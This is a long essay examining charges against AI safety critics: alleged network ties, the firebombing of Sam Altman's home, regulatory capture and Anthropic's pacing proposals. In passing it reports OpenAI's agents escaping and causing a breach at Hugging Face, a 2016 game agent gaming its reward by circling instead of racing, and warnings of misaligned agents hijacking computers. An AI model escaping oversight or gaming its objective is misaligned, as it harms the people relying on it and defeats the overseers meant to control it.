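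The signatories' personal comments differ widely. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" and wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, went much further: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

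Sam Altman also became more open to slowing AI development that summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls him a leading proponent of acceleration, but after the Hugging Face attack he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." In September Amodei called for coordinated pacing in an essay, and Altman agreed.

Protesters want a firmer commitment to pause, although one of their demands in March applied only "if everyone else does too", as Transformer put it. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

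PauseAI plainly wants a slowdown, Altman wants one under certain conditions, and it is doubtful that Achiam does. Many people who have nothing to do with effective altruism also want one. Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist wants the means to slow AI down, so if that made someone an unreliable witness, he would be unreliable too, including when he defended OpenAI.

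Effective altruists are divided over how much AI should matter. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 of them, which Singer cites, 61% would have spent the movement's resources on the present suffering of humans and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer, who has often objected to the attention some members give to extinction, says that concern about AI has since grown a lot inside and outside the movement. The movement's money has also helped to build advanced AI, which people who wanted only to slow AI down would be unlikely to fund. Yáñez-Richards notes that the movement's donors financed Anthropic's beginnings, and Open Philanthropy reportedly funded OpenAI too.

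### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, has made the most detailed attempt to show that the critics form a network. It alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that they exploited the Hugging Face attack, the open letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to do so. Its case consists of personal and financial connections. If the Review has them right, some would support its allegation much more strongly than others.

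It begins with accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It lists one for Page Hedley of Guidelight, opened in 2015, and others for leading figures at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. An account is weak evidence of someone's beliefs, because anyone can open one and the movement's critics post there too. Hedley's talk at an effective altruism conference in 2016 is much stronger evidence that he belonged to the movement, at least in the past.

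The Review also links people to the movement through their former employers. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Working at Longview suggests that Hedley shares some of the movement's priorities, but the grant adds almost nothing to that evidence, since FTX collapsed in 2022, before he became a director. The three people who wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face attack had all worked for organisations that the Review ties to effective altruism. If the Review is right about those ties, the three probably share some assumptions about AI risk, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated experts would be.

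The Review ties Guidelight's Steven Adler to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute, where it says he worked, and it calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist. But Crawford is best known for arguing that the world needs more technological progress, and he founded the institute to promote it, so a job there would, if anything, suggest that Adler doesn't want technology to slow down.

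The Review also reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three authors, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR started and once shared a home with Amodei. A marriage can create a conflict of interest if one spouse gains from what the other concludes, but the Review doesn't say what Christiano stood to gain from a report on OpenAI's agents. It adds that Redwood's founder once dated a woman who later went to prison for her role in FTX's collapse, which has no bearing on the report. Such connections are easy to find in a small industry. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, where Sankar works, but that is no reason to conclude that the Review was writing on Palantir's behalf.

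Grants could matter more, because an organisation may hesitate to contradict the people who fund it. Using public disclosures, the Review names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute as two of Encode's funders, and says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded and leads both. That overstates his role at the institute, which he founded with several other people and whose president for years was the physicist Max Tegmark. Shared funding would show that the groups have a common supporter, but not whether the money shaped their opinions or the funder chose groups that already agreed with him.

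The Review also says that Anthropic is among the largest contributors to two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who both introduced AI bills on 23 July. If so, that might indicate influence by a company, which is a different accusation from influence by a movement. The Review itself describes Obernolte's bill as an amended version of an earlier one, so he had probably started on it before he knew about the attack.

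The timing of Coxon's announcement is the Review's best evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The interview must have been arranged in advance, and Calvin and Kokotajlo may well have known what was coming, although they could also have seen the interview first. If they did know, that would show that the publicity was planned and the reposts weren't spontaneous, but not whether Coxon had described Anthropic accurately.

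The Review presents these events as a single campaign that ends with Amodei's essay. But it cites no message, meeting or instruction in which anyone planned the sequence, and OpenAI's own agents caused the event that started it. People who had worried about AI for ten years would probably have reacted to the attack in similar ways without any plan. The Review also wrongly describes the letter as a call for the government to slow development. It concedes that the recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", then asks what the movement's "ultimate motives" are without suggesting an answer.

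If its biographical details are right, the Review shows that many of the organisers, investigators and funders move in the same circles. This supports the claim that these critics, at least, form a network. It is much weaker evidence that the network has one aim, and it is barely relevant to whether their criticism of OpenAI was correct.

### Whether the aim explains the criticism

Some critics do want a slowdown, and that could affect what they say about developers. But people can also come to want a slowdown because of what they have seen of how developers govern themselves. Altman is the clearest example. According to Axios, he told interviewers that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and after the attack he talked of having to pace development. A reader who knows only that a critic wants slower development and that they think OpenAI was careless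 can't tell which opinion came first.

People with quite different aims also make some of the same criticisms. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru have criticised developers for years while complaining that talk of superintelligence distracts from AI's present harms. The most damaging facts about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, which itself called the episode a "warning shot". This suggests that people can think the company made serious mistakes without wanting to slow AI down.

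The charge is stronger against judgements of how serious something is. Anyone committed to a slowdown can fit almost any incident into the case for one. They can call a company careless if it fails to notice that its agents have escaped, and call the agents dangerous if it catches them at once. A critic who reasons like this will raise more false alarms. In the invented example from the discussion of Bayes' rule, a critic's objection raised the chance of a breach from 30% to 46%. If a wish for slower AI pushed that critic's rate of false alarms from 45% to 60%, the same objection would still raise the chance, but only to 39%.

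A better test is whether a critic ever reports anything that helps the company. Not For Private Gain did when it repeated testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had asked the company to delay models and met no resistance. PauseAI distinguished its charge that Google had broken the spirit of one commitment from the stronger charge that Google had violated another. Critics who only wanted to slow AI down would have had little reason to do either.

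Safety advocates can also answer that working together openly is normal in politics. Campaign groups of almost every kind share donors, find signatories, brief journalists and ask their friends to repost things. The press named Guidelight and Encode as supporters of the letter on the day it came out. The Review presents no evidence that any group hid who was behind a campaign, paid people to pose as independent supporters or told witnesses what to say, all of which would be much worse.

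These critics' views predate the events of 2026. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause in March 2023, and The Standard traces Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence back to the 2000s. This makes a secret plot less plausible. But someone who already wanted a pause in 2023 did not need the Hugging Face attack to persuade them, so their demand for a pause afterwards is weak evidence of how bad the attack was. Their reports of what happened can still be good evidence if others can check them.

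By Klement's reasoning, a critic's claim is not false just because the critic belongs to a movement, and membership hardly matters once others can check the claim.

### A close-knit field

Scholars have also described the network, in less hostile terms. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group whose members share ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In their account, the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

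This is better evidence of a network than a list of old employers, because it concerns how the field works and not just who knows whom. It also adds weight to Goldman's worry about biases shared by a whole research community. If newcomers learn what to worry about from the same forums and then get jobs from the same few organisations, a mistaken assumption could last a long time without anyone being dishonest. Transformer's writer, who is sympathetic to the field, admits that many of its best-known figures speak at the same conferences and share donors. But people in a close-knit field can still disagree about policy, as the comments on the July letter show.

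Independent checking would be an obvious remedy, but there may be very little of it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems behave acceptably even in the worst circumstances. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or a test by an external team of its central claim. This was a small pilot in which Navaie classified all the papers himself, and its margin of error means the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations. Navaie also lists limited independent verification among the habits of mainstream AI research, so the weakness is not unique to people who worry about catastrophe.

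He proposes a code of eight principles under which researchers would treat a claim that a system is safe as false until it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against the code. It also includes a procedure for deciding how much to disclose when publishing details might be dangerous or reveal commercial secrets. The code is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence, and it would not certify any AI system as safe.

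Navaie wrote the code for research papers, but the same habits would help with criticism of companies. An advocacy group could publish the documents behind an accusation, say what evidence would change its mind, and ask someone who does not share its donors or its views on the pace of AI development to check the accusation. Readers would then have much less need to know who its staff's friends are. As Navaie recognises, whoever adopts such rules first takes on extra work that rivals can avoid.

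### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most damaging use of associations concerns violence. Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, and that he told security guards there he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

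Transformer reports that he had written blog posts about AI's threat to human existence. He also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

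He faces state and federal charges. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and reports that a judge ordered him held pending trial. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In June, police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, and the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused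 of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The accused's use of PauseAI's forum does not make PauseAI responsible for a firebomb. There is even less reason to blame an evaluator that tests models or a nonprofit that reads corporate filings because it, like many critics of OpenAI, shares PauseAI's view that AI could be catastrophic. The accused posted 34 messages in two years, about one every three weeks, on a server that anyone could join. It would count heavily against PauseAI if its organisers had encouraged violence or ignored a threat on their server, but neither the number of messages nor the username shows that they did.

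A separate argument is that alarming rhetoric foreseeably leads some people to violence, even when the speakers sincerely condemn it. Transformer's writer suggests that a young man who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. The writer thinks the attack "may have been a foreseeable consequence" of warning the public about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

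That is plausible, and advocates who tell the public that everyone may die should take it seriously. It is also hard to test with one case, particularly if the accused was psychotic at the time. Much of the open enthusiasm for the attack came from social media users outside the AI safety world, while people inside it quickly condemned the attack. Transformer compares that enthusiasm to the praise for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024, a crime unrelated to fears of AI. Anger at powerful executives may explain the enthusiasm better than warnings about extinction do.

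If the argument about rhetoric is right, advocates should change how they speak, for instance by pairing every warning with something lawful that a frightened person can do. But the argument doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. A good doctor announcing an epidemic will choose words carefully because a panic could get people hurt, but a panic wouldn't be evidence that the epidemic isn't real.

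## The charge that safety warnings serve the companies

Safety advocates also face the charge that warnings about AI are good for the companies' business. This is more cynical than the charge that advocates want to slow AI down, which at least assumes that they mean what they say. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all described AI as a possible catastrophe while selling it, and many people conclude that the fear must help them somehow. If that is right, an outside advocate who repeats the warnings is helping the companies, perhaps without knowing it.

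There are three common explanations of how fear could benefit AI companies. The first is marketing, because an AI that could threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be useful to businesses. The second is distraction, because journalists and legislators who focus on extinction have less time for biased algorithms, plagiarism or exploited workers. The third is that frightened governments will write rules that only large firms can afford to follow, which would protect those firms from new competitors.

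People often make these accusations together, but each needs different evidence. Marketing depends on how customers and investors respond, and it can work without any law passing. Distraction could happen even if nobody at the companies intended it. The accusation about rules is the easiest to test because it concerns laws and proposals that anyone can read. The accusations can also conflict. A company that talked about danger only to sell its product would have little reason to ask, as Anthropic has, for an agency with the power to block that product.

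### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve firms within it. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something firms want and politicians can supply in return for votes and money. A law can subsidise firms, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes for their product or hold up prices. The few firms that benefit each gain a lot, so they organise to get such a law. The losses are spread across millions of customers, who each lose too little to organise against it.

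Politicians rarely admit to passing a law to enrich an industry. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, explained how they avoid admitting it. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same bans because they closed the legal competition for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers made money from it. The model doesn't imply that the Baptists were lying or wrong about alcohol.

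Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies and shielded them from startups and free, openly available models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest American banks grew larger. He also suspected some of the Baptists of being bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to criticise AI. But nearly everyone who works full time on a problem is paid for it, so pay alone doesn't show that someone is a bootlegger. Andreessen's firm invests in the kind of startups he says regulation would hurt.

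### Clark, Sacks and Anthropic's answer

The accusation became a public quarrel in October 2025. On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go and also "deeply afraid". In 2016 he and Dario Amodei had described a program meant to win a boat race in a video game. It scored more points by driving in circles and repeatedly setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. Clark thought companies training today's models to be helpful faced the same difficulty, and he worried that AI had begun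 to write parts of its own successors.

Parts of Clark's talk can be read as a sales pitch, but the measures he asked for would have burdened companies like his own. He praised Anthropic's latest model as excellent at coding just before he described signs that it seemed aware of being a tool. He also predicted a crisis, and said that public crises give policymakers cover for "more ambitious things". But he urged the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor harm to mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. He also suggested that people in his field talk a little less about bioweapons and self-improving AI and listen more to labour and religious groups, which counts against the charge that he was trying to distract the public from everyday harms.

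David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

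Amodei (2025) gave Anthropic's full answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts every firm with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also defended the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1.

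The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 crushes startups. The Senate vote also suggests that many people besides Anthropic wanted states to be free to act. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because most startups that buy Anthropic's models build products with them rather than train competing ones. Anthropic could profit from those customers while a law held back its actual rivals.

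The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei replied to Baker on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the largest companies and help smaller competitors. Sacks then attacked the idea of a regulatory agency, comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences and predicting long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn, who sided mostly with Amodei, noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training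 an advanced AI model, and an extra barrier does more harm to an industry with only a handful of possible entrants.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By then Anthropic wanted much more than the disclosure that SB 53 requires. In June 2026 it had proposed mandatory outside testing for dangerous capabilities and an agency that could block or withdraw models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

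In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and that safety work was falling behind. He also cited the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would let training continue but allow more time for checks.

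He proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with other governments, including China's. In the meantime they would restrict China's access to advanced chips.

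Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him the same day. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observed that in any other industry, three fierce competitors who suddenly agreed on how fast their products should improve would be called a cartel. The Italian newspaper still found the first step of the plan credible, because it requires Anthropic to give up money, privacy and managerial freedom. It saw more reason to suspect the other two steps, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

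The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* developed the objection using Yandle's model. Competitors in a cartel agree to limit output or competition so that they can all earn more. AI companies spend enormous sums on training because each fears that another will overtake it, and an agreement to slow down would let them spend less without that fear. Cartels also need a way to catch members who cheat, and the magazine compared the embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that once stopped American railways from secretly undercutting one another. The article also cited as a precedent a proposal by the president of General Electric during the Great Depression for government-backed trade associations to keep prices up.

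This is a serious argument, but it fits some of the companies better than others. The magazine's evidence of losses concerns OpenAI and Musk's xAI, whereas Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The comparison with the railways is inconclusive, since any honest agreement to slow down would need inspections too. The magazine also suspected that open models were "the real target", but Amodei had said in August that he wanted rules that left room for them.

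American competition law already guards against this danger. The law firm Holland &amp; Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A joint promise to slow development could fall into the first group, and a safety motive would then be unlikely to save it. The firm thinks companies would be safer if they invested in safety research together while each set its own timetable. Embedded evaluators are less of a problem, because a company can admit them without making any agreement with its rivals.

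Amodei acknowledged the difficulty and asked for a narrow waiver of the antitrust rules. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request from AI companies for a "broad exemption", so it matters a great deal which one a law would grant. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms feared a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", though they too wanted safety talks and proposed another way to structure them. Stan's (2026) *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* reports that four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. The consumers based their complaint on the companies' public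 statements.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its design. As an invented example, suppose the leading model scores 100 on some scale and a rival model scores 80. If a rule lets both improve by 5 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead and both companies save money. If the rule applies only to the strongest models, so that the leader gains 5 points a year and the rival 15, the rival catches up in two years. Amodei's limit on the rate of progress could have either effect. The exemptions for small firms in Anthropic's June proposal point towards the second, while a private agreement among the present leaders would make the first more likely.

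Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, after Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative site Hot Air, summarises the sequel's principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself and government power to block even the training of a model. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Hot Air took the essay as a scheme to put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. The delay is some evidence against that reading, because Anthropic lost time that its rivals could use.

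### Whether the predictions come true

If company leaders invented or inflated the danger for profit, we would expect experts with nothing to gain to worry less than the leaders do. We would also expect the leaders to have started warning only once they had something to sell, companies to be happy for their staff to issue warnings too, and the rules companies ask for to favour them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses the first two points and concludes that the cynical stories are "clearly false". Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, so he is not neutral, but most of his evidence is easy to check.

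He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) gives different figures from a survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so whether a majority did depended on the question. Most (68.3%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and respondents disagreed about whether slower progress would be better. The survey came from AI Impacts, a research group within the AI safety community, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer it.

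Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies made the danger up. Its thousands of respondents had published at leading conferences, and at least a large minority of them took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. The survey doesn't show Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff, because these totals don't compare the two groups.

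Alexander's individual examples are mixed in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company reportedly worth $3 billion and isn't worried, which is the reverse of what the charge predicts. But Alexander is wrong to say that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Some academics are unworried too. After Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon improve itself, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also quotes another academic, Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no real cause for concern.

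The history of the warnings is stronger evidence. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he debated the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on how to avoid such a race, and Hedley later helped to organise the July 2026 letter on pacing. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed.

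So these men did not invent the danger to sell products they already had, but their beliefs and their interests may never have been far apart. In the same 2015 text, Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who believes that, and then starts a company he considers one of the good ones, can sincerely ask for rules that help it.

Evidence about employees is thinner. Zvi Mowshowitz says that companies, and Anthropic in particular, discourage current staff from speaking about extinction, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that a company using fear as marketing would not silence its most frightened employees. This is one commentator's account, and he is a committed safety advocate. More than a thousand employees of leading companies signed the July letter, along with some of their bosses,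 which doesn't look like general censorship. A company using fear as marketing might also well want carefully worded warnings from its chief executive but not engineers telling reporters that the product could kill people, so silence among staff is weak evidence either way.

Investors should benefit from good marketing, but not all of them think the warnings help. Kahn reports that one investor, Baker, blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and feared that this was making business harder. Amodei replied that the industry had lost people's trust by failing to deliver benefits it had promised, such as cures for cancer. Baker's complaint suggests that advertising through fear can hurt the companies that do it, but it doesn't refute the marketing theory, since a warning might impress business customers while frightening voters.

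SB 53 and the June proposal put most of their burden on the largest firms. The proposed waiver is much closer to what Andreessen predicted, because it would let a few competitors discuss limits on their own development and would do little for small firms.

### Sincerity and profit

Even if Amodei believes what he says, his proposals could do harm. Yandle's model still applies when the people involved are sincere, and Anthropic's own account of its strategy shows how safety can benefit a company commercially. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. He presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may be, but it also means that a reputation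 for caution helps Anthropic hire people its competitors want.

A rule has the same effect whatever its author's motives. An exemption for small firms protects them even if a company proposed it only to look generous. A badly drafted antitrust waiver could let the leading developers divide up the market even if they all signed it out of fear for humanity. Knowing the author's motives helps when a proposal leaves decisions to its author, because people then have to guess what the author will decide.

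Karpf, who studies technology executives' public statements, takes a similar position. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But because Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, Karpf thinks the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei's worry is genuine. On this view, a warning from someone with a conflict of interest can be true, but someone else should decide how to respond to it.

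### Present harms and the TESCREAL critique

Researchers who study AI's present harms extend the distraction charge beyond the companies' motives. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the best-known version in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL ideologies, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements roughly share the hope that humans or their successors will use technology to outgrow their present limits. Gebru and Torres trace them to early twentieth-century eugenics, partly through their ideas about intelligence. They argue that the same beliefs produce both a promise of utopia and a threat of apocalypse, and that the threat makes believers want to be the first to build superhuman AI rather than deterring them from building it.

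That last point describes much of recent history, since people who feared AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. By Klement's reasoning about the origins of beliefs, this history is a poor guide to whether the fears are justified, but it could help explain which harms those in a field notice and which they overlook.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure this. She used a language model to help classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva also found that most developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination that would oblige the company to act, with exceptions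 at Nvidia and Cohere.

Her definitions explain some of the contrast. Each paper could belong to only one category, and she defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and safety as research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The growth of one field also doesn't prove that it took attention from the other, because the number of papers at these conferences nearly tripled over the period. The near-total absence of race from safety papers is harder to explain away, because systems built to prevent misuse can also treat groups differently.

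The charge does not require anyone at a company to be insincere. When *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the risks that Gebru had described, he answered that AI replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He had left Google and had no product to protect. A developer can still benefit when prominent scientists rank the harms this way, because discrimination by a system already in use can bring lawsuits now. Researchers have run experiments to test whether such warnings make the public care less about present harms.

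### Holding both charges

The charge that critics want to slow AI down and the charge that they serve the companies draw on opposite evidence. Amodei's debate with Yudkowsky in 2013 makes it less likely that he adopted his fears to sell a product, and more likely that he belongs to a movement with a cause. Anthropic's share sale makes the commercial motive more likely and the cause less likely. An opponent who uses the debate to call him a zealot and the share sale to call him a fraud needs to explain how he can be both, because otherwise no possible discovery could count in his favour.

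The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI safety, distinguishes two camps. Committed believers around effective altruism would like to halt AI, while a corporate camp led by Anthropic says the danger is manageable as long as the right people are in charge. The newsletter thinks most members of both camps are sincere, and that both camps want to decide who may build advanced AI. These two claims are consistent with each other and close to what Yandle described. In a companion article, The Dossier reports that Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a possible "Trojan horse" that would protect incumbents.

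But the newsletter also claims that the camps agree completely in opposing smaller companies and open models, though PauseAI, for one, wants Anthropic to stop too. Hot Air describes an even closer alliance, calling the AI safety field a creature of Amodei and his associates, although Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before Anthropic existed.

Yandle's Baptists could support the same law as the bootleggers and still report a bootlegger to the police. Safety advocates are in a similar position when they criticise a developer. A watchdog that accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise does not help its sales, even if the watchdog also supports a law that would suit the company. The capture charge is therefore a good reason to read that law closely and ask who gains from it, but it is not a reason to dismiss the accusation.

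## Who funds the critics, and OpenAI's subpoenas

Most people who monitor AI companies for a living depend on grants. Much of that money comes from technology fortunes, and some of the donors have invested in AI. In 2025 OpenAI suspected that its rivals were secretly paying its critics, so it used a lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits.

### What a conflict of interest is

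Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, gave a widely used definition of conflict of interest in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. Professionals have a primary duty, such as a doctor's duty to her patients or a researcher's to the truth, and secondary interests, such as income. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have too much influence on judgements about the primary duty. Thompson saw nothing wrong with the secondary interest itself, since doctors have to earn a living.

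On this definition, a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even if she prescribes every drug correctly. Thompson wanted rules to define conflicts this way because outsiders can find out about her shares but rarely about her motives. He considered a conflict worse when the interest is large, the person has wide discretion, a mistake would hurt many people, and nobody reviews the decision.

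People often use "conflict of interest" to mean bias, shared belief or corruption, which are different things. Bias is an actual slant in someone's judgement, and it may have nothing to do with money. A donor and a researcher who both fear AI share a belief, and they will agree about a great deal without either of them gaining by it. Corruption means that someone has sold their judgement, as a nonprofit would if a rival of OpenAI paid it to invent complaints. If a shareholder in that rival gave the nonprofit an ordinary grant, the nonprofit would have a conflict of interest when it wrote about OpenAI, but its complaints might all be accurate.

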